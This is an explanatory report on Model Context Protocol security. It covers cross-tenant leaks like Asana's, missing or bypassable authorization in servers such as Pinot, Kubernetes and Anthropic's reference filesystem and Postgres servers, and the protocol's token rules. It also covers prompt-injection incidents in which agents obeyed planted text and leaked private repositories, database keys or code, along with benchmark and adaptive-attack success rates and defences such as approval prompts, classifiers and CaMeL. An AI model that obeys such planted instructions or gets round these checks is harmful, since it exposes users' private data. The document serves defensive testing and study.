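*f*(*q*, Ana) when he should receive *f*(*q*, Ben).

Adversa's explanation of the Asana incident would fit this pattern. Two companies ask for the tasks due this week, and the second gets the first one's list.

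A test with one account can't reveal this, because Ana and Ben are then the same user and get identical answers. A load test that simulates a thousand users on one account has the same weakness. A tester with one account and two clients might notice the message-number bug if the clients sent different requests at the same time, but would still miss the shared credential.

A test with two accounts can find this fault only if their requests overlap. If Tom asks after the server has answered Priya, he overwrites an entry the server no longer needs. The next table shows which tests can find each kind of fault.

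| Test | Message-number bug | Shared credential | Answers cached without the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, one client | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Two tenants, one request after another | Misses it | Can find it | Can find it |
| Two tenants, overlapping requests | Can find it | Can find it | May miss it if the cache is still empty |

Testers also have to check whose records an answer contains. In the message-number example, Tom's client gets a well-formed answer to a valid request, so a test that checks only for error codes would pass.

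### Testing with two tenants at once

The tester sets up two tenants on a test installation, each with its own user, client and token. The tester then gives each tenant a task, a comment, a team and an uploaded file as canary records, with names unique to that tenant, because the Asana bug could have exposed all of these. Both tenants should also have a project with the same ordinary name, such as "Spring plan", so that they can send identical requests with different correct answers.

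A script can send the tool calls without a language model. The fault doesn't depend on planted instructions, and raw results are easier to compare than summaries.

If *C*(*u*) is the set of canaries that belong to tenant *u*, every answer *r* that *u* receives must satisfy

canaries(*r*) ⊆ *C*(*u*).

Each request must also get its own answer. The tester should investigate timeouts, because the missing answer may have gone to the other tenant.

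#### Overlapping requests

The two tenants' clients start fresh so that their message numbers match. The first client sends a slow request, such as a search through many tasks, and the second sends its own before that request finishes. The clients then swap roles. To test for a shared server object, the tester connects the first client, connects the second, and then sends a request from the first.

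One clean run means little because the timing varies. If a share *p* of overlapping pairs leaks, and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one leak in *n* pairs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one pair of requests in a hundred leaks, a tester needs 300 pairs for a 95 percent chance of finding the fault, or about 30,000 if one in ten thousand leaks. A developer who can change the test server can do better by holding the first request open until the second arrives, which makes the message-number bug appear almost every time.

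#### Repeated cached reads

To test a cache, the tester requests "Spring plan" as one tenant, sends the same request as a second tenant, and then repeats it as the first. The tester then removes one user's access to the project and repeats the request as that user, because the server should not return an old copy to someone who has lost access. The test should be run with each tenant going first after a restart, because the outcome of the GitHub bug depended on who the first user was.

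#### An expired first token

The tester restarts the server, connects the first tenant and then the second, and lets the first token expire. Asana's current access tokens last one hour. Clients can renew them without asking the user, so the tester has to switch renewal off.

After the token expires, the first tenant should get an authorization error and the second tenant's requests should still work. If the second tenant's requests start to fail, the server has probably been using the first tenant's credential for them. If the first tenant still gets data, the server may be returning stored answers without checking the token.

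Testing GitHub's server also requires two issues in Ben's public repository, one from an outsider and one from Ana, who should have no push access there. Lockdown mode should hide both issues from Ben's agent before and after Ana's token expires. A script that tests only the outsider's issue could miss the wrong identity in the cache.

#### Live services

These tests are harder to run on a live service. A large service may run many copies of the server program, and each copy of GitHub's server had its own cache. If the two tenants' requests reach different copies, the tester won't find the shared credential. Usually only the vendor can direct both tenants to one copy. The tests could also return a real customer's records, so an outside tester should ask the vendor for a separate installation.

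UpGuard recommends detailed logs of every request. To investigate a mix-up, the vendor needs logs that show who made each request, which tenant owned the returned records and which connection received them. The vendor can then tell a customer whether its data reached another company.

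## Permission checks inside the server and what the protocol requires

A tester can use a script instead of an AI assistant to look for bugs like Asana's and many other faults in MCP servers. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a lesson for security testers, treats an MCP server as a web API, which accepts requests from any program that can send them. Anyone who can reach the server can therefore write a tool call by hand.

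Some safeguards exist only in the assistant. Priya's application may ask her to approve each call, and its developer may have told the model never to open the payroll folder. An attacker who calls the server directly avoids both, leaving only the checks in the server and the system behind it. A server can fail by not requiring a login, by hiding a tool without blocking it, by accepting a session ID as proof of identity, or by setting a limit that crafted input can bypass.

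### Servers that ask for no login

StarTree publishes an MCP server for Apache Pinot, a database for analyzing data as it arrives, such as clicks on a website. Akamai, a network and security company, found that versions of the server up to 1.1.0 required no login when an operator ran them over HTTP. The server listened on all the machine's network interfaces, so anyone who could reach the machine could send queries.

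The server checked only that each query began with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading data, so a stranger could read any table. Akamai adds that the flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10, could allow a full remote takeover of the database. Akamai clearly explains how an attacker could read the tables but doesn't show how that would lead to a takeover, so the claim about reading data is better supported.

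Akamai contacted StarTree on 30 September 2025, and two weeks later the server had an optional OAuth login, which operators have to enable. Akamai reports that the weak query check is still in the code, so a login reduces the number of people who can exploit the flaw but doesn't fix it.

Akamai found a smaller exposure in a server for Alibaba RDS, a managed database service. One component, which helps a model write queries by finding descriptions of relevant tables, returned these descriptions to anyone who could reach it. They can contain table names and column definitions but not customers' records. An attacker can still use them. In the Supabase demonstration, for example, the planted message named the table that held the keys. Alibaba decided not to fix the exposure, and Akamai reported it to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps coordinate vulnerability disclosure.

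To test for a missing login check, the tester sends a tool call with no token from a machine other than the server's. A call from the server's own machine isn't enough, because a server may accept local requests and refuse remote ones.

### A hidden tool that still runs

Kubernetes is software that runs applications across a group of machines. The program mcp-server-kubernetes lets an agent manage such a group, and its operator could restrict the agent to read-only tools, non-destructive tools, or a chosen list. According to GitHub's *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026), versions before 3.6.0 applied these restrictions only when a client requested the list of tools. If a client called a hidden tool by name, the server ran it.

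Fluid Attacks' *Authentication mechanism absence or evasion In mcp-server-kubernetes* describes a test of all three settings on a running installation. Under each setting, the deletion tool was missing from the list, but a direct call to it succeeded. The server could also require a token, but the token controlled only who could connect, so a connected client could still use every tool. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* gives the severity as 8.8 out of 10.

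An operator who tried the settings with an assistant could easily have thought they worked, because a model normally chooses from the tools it can see. But *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports experiments with four applications, including Cursor and Claude Desktop, in which tools had disappeared from the list but still appeared in the conversation. If the model asked for such a tool, the application sent the call anyway. A hidden tool may therefore run without any outsider contacting the server.

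The security company Corgea describes a similar fault in Obot, a gateway that connects a company's employees to many MCP servers. If an administrator makes the personnel system's server available to only two people, other employees don't see it in Obot's menus, but one who knows the server's identifier can send a request to its address and get a list of its tools. The employee can then send a tool call, which the gateway would carry out with a stored token for the personnel system. This is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, and it doesn't require a model to read planted text.

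A tester can check for both faults by saving the full list of tools as an administrator, signing in as a restricted user, and calling each tool missing from that user's list. The calls should act on disposable data, since some may succeed.

### A session number as proof of identity

Before July 2026, an MCP server could give each client a session number, which the client repeated with later requests so the server could link them. Some servers mistakenly check the user's login only at the start and accept the number alone after that. On such a server, if Priya's session number is 4182, Tom can send 4182 and receive her files.

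The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes this attack but doesn't name a product that suffered it. There is more evidence for a closely related fault, which Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call "caller identity confusion" in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. After the first user authorizes the server, it reuses that authorization for every later call, whoever sends it. An attacker who can reach the server doesn't even need a session number.

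Huang and colleagues blame the developers of individual servers, not the protocol. This is fair for servers that follow the authorization rules, because those rules require a token with every request and a developer who ignores the token has made a mistake. Other servers may have no standard way to identify the caller.

The same mistake is possible with handles, the identifiers that replaced sessions in July 2026. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that a handle is only text in a conversation, so a prompt injection could reveal it, and that it is then a valid credential. It is one only if the server accepts it from anybody. The guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication, and recommends storing each one together with the user's identity, which the server takes from the verified token:

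key = (user, handle).

If Tom sends Priya's handle, the server looks for (Tom, 4182) and finds nothing. The lookup fails even if the handle is easy to guess, so checking that handles look random isn't enough. A tester also needs to send one user's handle with another user's token, and then with no token.

### Limits that crafted input escapes

The last kind of fault occurs in servers that apply a restriction but misinterpret the caller's request. Two of the best-known examples come from the reference servers that Anthropic, MCP's creator, published for other developers.

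#### An allowed folder

Anthropic's filesystem server lets an agent work with files in folders that the user has approved. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* explains that the server compared the start of the requested path with the approved folder's path. Suppose Priya approves `/work/library`. The path `/work/library-fees/offer.txt` starts with the same characters, so the server allows it, although it belongs to a different folder. If *d* is the approved folder and *x* the requested path, the server checked

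startsWith(*x*, *d*)

when it should have checked

*x* = *d* or startsWith(*x*, *d* + "/").

The security company Cymulate reported the same flaw and a second one involving symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A link inside the approved folder could lead the server to a file anywhere on the disk. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53110* dates the first flaw's disclosure to 1 July 2025, and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) records the second a day later. Version 2025.7.1 fixed both.

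Cymulate writes that the first flaw gave unrestricted access outside the approved folder. This seems too strong, because by itself the flaw reaches only paths that begin with the same characters as the approved folder's path. Reaching the rest of the disk requires the flaw with links.

#### Read-only queries

Anthropic's reference server for Postgres was supposed to let an agent read a database without changing it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports a way around this limit that allowed any SQL command. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL* explains that the server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of commands in which Postgres refuses changes. The server never checked whether a query contained several commands, so the first could end the transaction and the next could change the data.

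Anthropic's server had been out of support for six weeks when Datadog published this in August 2025, yet its package still had about 21,000 downloads a week. Some of those downloads are automated, so the figure doesn't measure users, but retiring a server doesn't remove it from use. Trend Micro describes a similar problem with Anthropic's reference server for the SQLite database, which has an SQL injection flaw and no planned patch. Developers had already copied that server's code into their own projects.

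Other developers have made the same mistake. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, a database server from ExecuteAutomation accepted any input that began with `SELECT`, even if another command followed.

The MCP server for Apache Doris, another analytics database, had much more elaborate protection. It verified each user's token, assigned the user a clearance level and checked queries before running them. Akamai found that it did not check the database name, one of the five values sent with a query. The server put this name in front of the query, and its checker looked only at the first part of the combined text. Someone with access to a connected client could put SQL into the name and run any command on the database. Apache issued a patch about a month after Akamai reported the flaw.

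The Pinot, Doris, ExecuteAutomation and filesystem checks all tested how the input started. A longer check would be better, but a server that filters SQL has to cover every way of writing a forbidden command. The database doesn't have this problem, because it can check the operation it is about to perform.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives the same advice about its own Postgres server, whose read-only check also failed. AWS (2026) recommends connecting the server through a database role with only the privileges it needs, so that the limit holds "regardless of what SQL reaches it". It also warns against using an administrator's role, which would be exempt from row-level security, as the agent's role was in the Supabase case.

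A faulty check can also help an attacker who has no access to the server. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a flaw in the same read-only check, fixed in version 1.1.7. An outsider could put a crafted database command into content that the server processes for a logged-in user. On a customer-managed Postgres installation, the command could then run programs on the database's machine. This attack combines planted text with a faulty check, so a tester who finds either one should look for the other.

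To test an access limit, the tester needs a target just outside it. If the server is limited to one folder, the target can be a canary file in a neighboring folder with a similar name. If the connection is read-only, it can be a disposable table that the tester tries to change through the server. The tester then inspects the table as an administrator, because an error message from the server doesn't prove that the table is unchanged. The change may have happened before the error.

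### How common such faults are

Akamai used an automated AI tool to examine how about 300 official MCP servers handled authentication, authorization and commands to the systems behind them. It describes flaws in the Doris, Pinot and Alibaba RDS servers, which it calls "representative samples of a broader problem", but doesn't report how many of the others had flaws. These three are about 1 percent of the servers examined, but the true rate could be higher because Akamai may not have published every flaw it found and its tool may have missed some.

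Huang and colleagues studied many more servers, 6,137 in all, using a program called MCPAuthChecker. It finds the points where a tool call enters a server's code and follows the code to sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file. It checks whether the server authorizes the particular caller along the way. Where the code leaves this unclear, it makes test calls. It found that 2,846 servers (46.4 percent) were missing authorization, or cached or reused it between calls. Among servers for software developers, the share was 52 percent.

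These figures describe the servers' code, which doesn't show who can reach each server. A cached login may do no harm if a developer runs the server on a laptop for personal use and no one else can connect, but the same code becomes dangerous once the server is on a network. The researchers' attack works only if a legitimate user has already authorized the server and the attacker can send it calls.

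They also examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found that 8 (9 percent) had authentication problems that could let attackers run commands remotely. Others had already reported two of these. The 9 percent can't be compared directly with the 46.4 percent, because the projects were more popular and the fault was more serious, but the 9 percent is still a better guide to what an attacker could do to a well-known project.

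Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six public directories. They checked the code of servers from only four of the directories and found exploitable flaws in 833, so dividing 833 by 67,057 gives a misleading rate of 1.2 percent. They searched for problems such as SQL injection, and a server with none of these can still lack a login.

Internet scans, by contrast, show which servers outsiders can reach but little about the code. Kale reports that Censys, which maps devices on the internet, found 12,520 exposed MCP services in April 2026, though an exposed service may still require a login. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* reports another scan, which found 1,862 servers that supposedly required no login. The researchers tested only a random sample of these, and every server in it responded without a login.

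That result is alarming, but its strength depends on the sample size, which Techzine doesn't give. If *n* servers all respond without a login, the researchers can be 95 percent confident only that the share requiring one is below roughly 3/*n*. That is 3 percent for a sample of 100 and, by the exact calculation, about 26 percent for a sample of 10. Techzine also doesn't specify what the researchers requested, and a server may openly list its tools but require a login to use them. Neither scan covers servers inside company networks, where many of the most sensitive ones probably run.

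The 46.4 percent rate of insecure servers comes from published code, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 12,520 exposed services are insecure. People who put a server on the internet may be more or less careful than average, and none of the studies measures this.

Draxlr, which sells database software, reports that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only limits in 14 SQL servers in July 2026. That count can't be turned into a rate without the number of servers he tested. Draxlr misdates the Datadog study by eight months, so its summary of Hildebrand's findings needs checking against his own work.

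The studies show that these faults occur in popular and official software as well as in hobby projects, but not how many companies are exposed.

### What the protocol has required

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces five versions of the protocol, starting with one that had no authorization rules. Together with the specifications, the article gives this history:

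| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No rules; developers make their own arrangements |
| 26 March 2025 | Rules based on OAuth 2.1; servers that use them must validate tokens |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must state which server a token is for; servers must reject tokens meant for another |
| 25 November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves with a web address that describes them |
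| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer's name if a login response includes one |

MCP has had rules for OAuth tokens, which prove who is calling, since March 2025, so Dhamsania's conclusion that it "never standardized how you prove who's calling" is too strong. But these rules have always been optional, including in the November version, Model Context Protocol (2025). The Pinot server could therefore have no login without breaking any binding rule of the authorization specification.

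The issuer check guards against mix-up attacks. A client may log in through several authorization servers, the services that issue tokens. An attacker who controls one of them may trick the client into sending that server a login code issued by a legitimate one. The client must now compare the issuer's name in the response with the one it expected. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also requires a client to store its credentials separately for each issuer and forbids reusing them with another.

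These rules protect the login and are important when an attacker tries to steal a token, but nobody stole one in the GitHub, Supabase or Asana cases.

#### Binding a token to one server

The most important change came in June 2025. Suppose Priya uses one MCP server for her projects and another, run by a different company, to book meeting rooms. If the project server accepted any valid token from their shared login service, a dishonest booking company could open her projects with the token she sent it.

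Binding prevents this. When Priya's client requests a token, the request includes the address of the server the token is for, and the login service records that address in the token as its "audience". Before doing anything else, a server compares the audience with its own address, so the project server rejects a token meant for the booking server.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that binding a token to one server works only if the login service supports it, although clients must send the server's address in any case. A thief can still use a stolen token that is bound this way at the server it was meant for.

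The protocol also forbids an MCP server from passing the client's token on to the system behind it. If the server did this, that system's logs could show the wrong source for a request, and a client could avoid limits that the server was supposed to enforce.

If *T* is the token, *s* the server and *q* the request, the rules amount to

valid(*T*) ∧ audience(*T*) = *s* ∧ needed(*q*) ⊆ scopes(*T*).

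For a request about a particular record *r*, a safe server also needs

may(user(*T*), *q*, *r*),

which means that this user may do this to this record. The protocol can standardize the first expression because it uses only the token and the request. The second depends on each product's own data, and the server's developers have to write it.

### Would today's rules have prevented the three main cases?

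#### GitHub

Full compliance with the protocol would not have stopped the GitHub leak. The owner's token was valid, was meant for GitHub's server, and had the permissions needed for every call. If the server ran on the owner's machine and took its token from the environment, most of the authorization rules would not have applied. Neither expression above checks who wrote the issue, so both are true for all three calls.

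The recommendation that clients request only the scopes they need might have helped. When a call requires more, the server can refuse it and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask the user for it. If GitHub's server had treated private repositories as a separate scope, the owner would have seen a request for access to them after asking only about public issues, and could have noticed that something was wrong.

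But this protection is likely to weaken over time. The Agentic AI Foundation says clients should keep the scopes they requested earlier when they ask for new ones. An owner who gave the agent access to private repositories for a legitimate task on Monday might not be asked for permission on Tuesday, when instructions in a stranger's issue lead the agent to seek the same access.

#### Supabase

Today's rules would not have prevented the Supabase leak either, because they mostly govern the connection between the client and the server. The failure was behind the server, in the database role that ran the agent's queries. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) points out that the specification lets the developer decide how a server logs in to the systems behind it.

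The ban on passing tokens along requires a separate credential but doesn't limit how powerful that credential may be. A server would comply whether it got a new token for the same user, with only that user's rights, or used an administrator's password for everyone. AWS's advice to give database roles only the permissions they need would have helped much more.

#### Asana

Whether a compliant server could have had Asana's bug depends on what counts as compliance. The current rules require servers to "take all necessary steps to ensure no data is returned to unauthorized parties". A server that gives one company's tasks to another breaks this rule, so a fully compliant server could not have had the bug.

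The requirement specifies a result but not how to achieve it. Asana's engineers could have validated every token, checked its audience and believed that they complied. If Asana's bug resembled the message-number bug in the TypeScript kit, those checks would not have caught it.

The requirement was in the version of the Model Context Protocol dated 18 June 2025, two weeks after Asana took its server offline. A narrower rule in the March 2025 version required servers that relied on another company's login service to keep a secure record of which outside token belonged to which MCP token. A server that confused two users' credentials might have broken that rule, but the public record doesn't show whether Asana's did.

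The July 2026 version could make some mix-ups less likely, because each request now carries information that servers used to store from the start of a connection. It also adds a label that marks certain results as public or private, which determines whether shared caches between the client and the server may keep them. The label is required on lists of tools and on documents that the server offers, but not on the results of tool calls, which an assistant would normally use to look up a task. The label also doesn't control what the server stores internally. A server could therefore follow the new caching rule and still give Priya's tasks to Tom.

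## Whether the model, a filter or the user can stop the leak

An agent can follow a stranger's instructions even when its token is valid and the server is compliant. After the agents in the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations read the planted text, the model could still have ignored it, a filter could have flagged it, or the user could have refused one of the tool calls. Models have become much harder to fool since 2025, but how much harder depends heavily on the attacker and the number of attempts allowed.

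### The model's own resistance

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner ran the GitHub attack on Claude 4 Opus, which they considered highly aligned, and the model followed what they call relatively simplistic instructions. They concluded that alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, is not enough. One successful attack on one model is weak evidence about later models. They also argue that training cannot anticipate the security needs of every organization that uses a model, and this argument doesn't depend on which model was tested.

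Researchers usually measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instructions. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

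The 0.5 percent figure is the share of attempts that succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35 percent. The second figure is more useful to somebody deciding whether to connect an agent to a public issue page, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. However, the competition made attacks easier by letting attackers see the conversation and know which tool call they had to cause. Real attackers have to guess much of this.

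Developers publish similar figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. The rate within 15 attempts was 5.5 percent for the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). In September, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the model's results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card.

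TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's rates in OpenAI's own tests were about 0.05 percent for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, and 3.77 percent for indirect attacks. The 2025 leaks all came from text that the agent read, so the indirect rate is the relevant one.

#### Attackers who revise their text

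A benchmark of fixed attacks measures how a model handles text that somebody wrote earlier, often for a different model. An adaptive attacker sees what the agent did and tries again with new wording. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares the two on 1,024 tasks with seven agents, giving the attacker up to 64 attempts at each task. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Success with the original text | Success within 64 attempts |
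|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |

With the original text, Sonnet 5 looks about four times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5, but against an adaptive attacker it is less than half as vulnerable. A company that chose between them by the first column could end up with the model that is more vulnerable to an adaptive attacker.

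The rates also depend on the attacker's goal. The adaptive attacks that tried to change something in an application succeeded 7.90 percent of the time against Sonnet 5 and 28.52 percent against GPT-5.5. Those that only tried to influence the agent's answer succeeded 40.57 and 81.43 percent of the time. The GitHub leak required a new pull request and the Supabase leak required a new message, so the lower rates are the closer comparison for both. The higher rates are closer for the GitLab Duo attack, which leaked data through the agent's answer.

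In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave their attackers more attempts. They built 100 scenarios in which the planted text asks for a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user is booking a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a set of vital signs. They chose harmless goals because a model that has accepted a stranger's instructions may still refuse an obviously harmful action, which makes it look more resistant than it is. The GitHub case is similar, since adding a section to a README also looks harmless.

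A group of cooperating AI agents attacked each scenario up to 320 times, with Google's protections outside the model turned off. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in 66 of the 100 scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download and run, each did so in one. Kurakin and colleagues note that fixed attacks taken from Gray Swan's competition succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models, so a model that resists nearly all fixed attacks can still lose a third of the scenarios to a persistent attacker.

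The attacker's skill also mattered. Within 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attack in every scenario when Gemini 3.8 Flash ran it, but in only 87 scenarios when another copy of Argon did. An unchanged model can therefore become easier to attack after its release because attackers have obtained a better model.

The measured success rate also depends on how the runs are judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, an AI judge counted 19.6 percent of attack runs as successful on average, while a rule-based check counted 15.4 percent. And because all these tests use their own scenarios, none of the rates is the chance that a current model would publish the pacman owner's salary.

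### How a low rate grows

As with the overlapping requests in the Asana tests, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the 0.2 percent reported for Opus 5, *p* is 0.002:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 18.1% |
| 500 | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% |

Attempts are not quite independent, because a failure is evidence about the next attempt and the chance of success varies. For 15 attempts the formula gives a success rate of 3.0 percent, but the system card reports 2.0. The gap is much larger for an older model in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. One strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, so the formula gives 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent, probably because some targets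 are easy and others almost immune, and repeating an attack on an immune target achieves little.

An attacker who learns has the opposite effect. In the Google DeepMind test, Argon's attack succeeded in 13 percent of the scenarios within 150 attempts. At a constant rate, it would have succeeded in about 26 percent within 320 attempts, but it succeeded in 34 percent. Part of this difference may be due to chance, since the test had only 100 scenarios.

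A real attacker who doesn't care whose data leaks can target many owners instead of trying the same one repeatedly. At a leak rate of 0.2 percent, someone who opens one issue in each of 500 repositories, all run by owners with comparable agents, can expect about one leak. Treating the attempts as independent is more reasonable here, because the targets are separate.

### Warnings and classifiers

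Supabase put a warning around the results of each query, telling the model not to follow any commands inside them. It tested the warning on less capable models, which it expected to be easier to fool. It also tried classifiers, separate models that identify dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". It gives no success rates, so we can't tell how large the reduction was.

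But a warning reaches the model as more text, alongside the customer's message, and the model may give more weight to either.

A warning that works on a weaker model may not work on a stronger one. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and it was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Supabase's tests on weaker models were worth running, but each model that developers use needs its own tests.

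A classifier that reads only the suspicious text can't see who gave an order. Siu and colleagues give the example of an order to delete a file, which can be routine cleanup or sabotage depending on who gave it. The classifier will block both or pass both, depending on how strict it is. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner report that many off-the-shelf detectors missed their attack, though they don't name any, and Invariant was selling an alternative.

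Testers also need to know whether a filter's low attack success rate was measured against attackers who could adapt to it. Kurakin and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Milad Nasr and others let the attacker revise the text used against twelve published defences. Attack success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90 percent.

The best reported result for filters comes from Anthropic's "auto mode". According to The Space Lab, it examines what Claude reads and has a separate classifier review risky actions before they run. Checking the action is an improvement because software can compare a proposed call with the user's request. The table below shows results for Anthropic's models with and without extra safeguards. The first two rows come from VentureBeat's reporting on both system cards.

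| Model and setting | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 5, browser | Not stated | 3.70% | 0% |

The rows describe different tests, so they don't show a trend. The zero comes from 129 scenarios, and if these were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3 percent (three divided by 129). The result is still impressive, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* rightly treats it as important. But it applies to Anthropic's own software, so a developer who runs the same model in another company's editor gets the model's resistance but may not get the additional checks.

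### The approval prompt

An application that follows the protocol's recommendation shows the user a tool's name and arguments and waits for permission before running it. In the GitHub demonstration, the owner would first have seen a request to read pacman's issues, which was expected. The next request was to read a private repository, which was odd because the owner had asked only about pacman. The last was to publish text that included a salary. An attentive owner could have stopped the leak by refusing either of the last two requests.

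If the owner chooses "Always Allow", the application stops asking for approval. In the Supabase case, reading the tickets, reading the keys and writing the keys into a ticket all used SQL. If the permission applies to the tool that runs SQL, a developer who chooses "Always Allow" for the harmless first query also approves the later queries that steal the keys.

#### Approval fatigue

Users have good reasons to click "Always Allow". An agent may make dozens of calls in one task, and almost all of them are harmless. DevClass argues that checking every call becomes a burden in intensive use, and that a prompt protects users only if they examine every detail. Supabase warns its customers about fatigue and says "it will happen". Milanta and Beurer-Kellner add that users who choose "Always Allow" stop monitoring what the agent does.

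I find this convincing, but none of the three gives a figure for how many users do so or how quickly their attention declines. A developer who has approved a thousand harmless queries has learned that reading them wastes time. A company can plant a query that reads `integration_tokens` among ordinary ones and measure how many developers still notice it.

#### Prompts that don't help an attentive user

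Supabase also tells users to make sure the whole prompt is on screen, because an attacker can place the harmful part of a long call out of view. Even when everything is visible, a "vibe coder" who relies on the agent to write SQL may be unable to tell a safe query from a dangerous one.

Some leaks never trigger an approval prompt. In the GitLab Duo attack, the browser sent the stolen code when it loaded an image, and browsers load images automatically.

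Reviewing the agent's work afterwards is an unreliable way to catch a leak. Dziemian and colleagues observe that users tend to read only the agent's final answer, and that the record of tool calls is usually too long and complex to inspect. Most of the competition's scenarios therefore required the attacker to keep any sign of the attack out of the final answer, and participants still succeeded 8,648 times.

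Fewer prompts would probably work better. If the application asked only when private information was about to reach new readers, the pacman owner would have seen a single prompt showing the text and who would be able to read it. The application would need to know where the information came from and who could read the destination. Software can track both, and an application that does so can often enforce the rule without asking anyone.

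### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of actions

Kurakin and colleagues distinguish training and filtering from defences that apply systems security principles to the whole agent, such as CaMeL and FIDES. Supabase recommends CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") to developers who run the whole system, including the model. CaMeL uses a "privileged" model to control what happens and a "quarantined" model to handle the untrusted data.

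Applied to the developer who wanted to see the latest support tickets, such a division could work as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the developer's request but no tickets. It writes a plan: fetch the latest tickets, have them summarized, show the summaries.
2. An ordinary program carries out the plan and fetches the tickets.
3. The program passes the tickets to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return text.
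4. The program shows the summaries to the developer, and the privileged model never reads them.

The customer's planted message still reaches a model and may completely control its output, so the summary may be nonsense. But no step in the plan reads the keys, and that model cannot add a step that does.

In the notation of Siu and colleagues, an ordinary agent chooses each action from the prompt *p*, its memory *Mₜ* and the record *Tr*ₜ₋₁, which contains whatever strangers wrote. With the division, the model chooses the whole plan beforehand:

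(*a*₁, …, *aₙ*) ~ *f*( · | *p*, *M* )

The plan no longer depends on the record, so strangers' text cannot change which steps the plan contains. This holds only if the memory is also free of their text.

#### Data inside a safe plan

Text from strangers can still affect the values that the steps use. Suppose the developer asks the agent to e-mail each customer a summary of their account at the address given in their ticket. If an attacker puts another customer's number in their ticket, the agent follows the developer's plan and sends that customer's summary to the attacker.

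Information-flow control addresses this by tracking where data came from and where it may go. In the example, the summary would carry a label naming the customer it belongs to, and the program would refuse to send it to anyone else. Microsoft's FIDES uses this approach to block indirect prompt injection "deterministically", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. This means a fixed rule decides instead of a model. The rule that compares the readers of two GitHub repositories works the same way.

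If the labels and the rule are correct, even a skilled attacker gains nothing by repeating or rewording the message, because every attempt fails for the same reason.

#### The tasks it excludes

An agent that must plan before it reads anything is less flexible. Such a plan suits a request to list the open issues but not a request to fix them, because the right change to the code depends on the content of each issue. The developer could let the privileged model read the issues and revise its plan, but then strangers would again influence which actions it chooses. Lockdown mode is also least useful for this kind of work.

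Someone also has to label the data and write the rules, and a wrong label can block a proper request or permit a leak. Supabase doesn't estimate how many of its users' tasks would fail under such a design. Most of those users couldn't adopt it by themselves. A developer who connects Cursor to Supabase's server doesn't control the part of Cursor that chooses the next call, so Cursor's makers would have to build the division into it.

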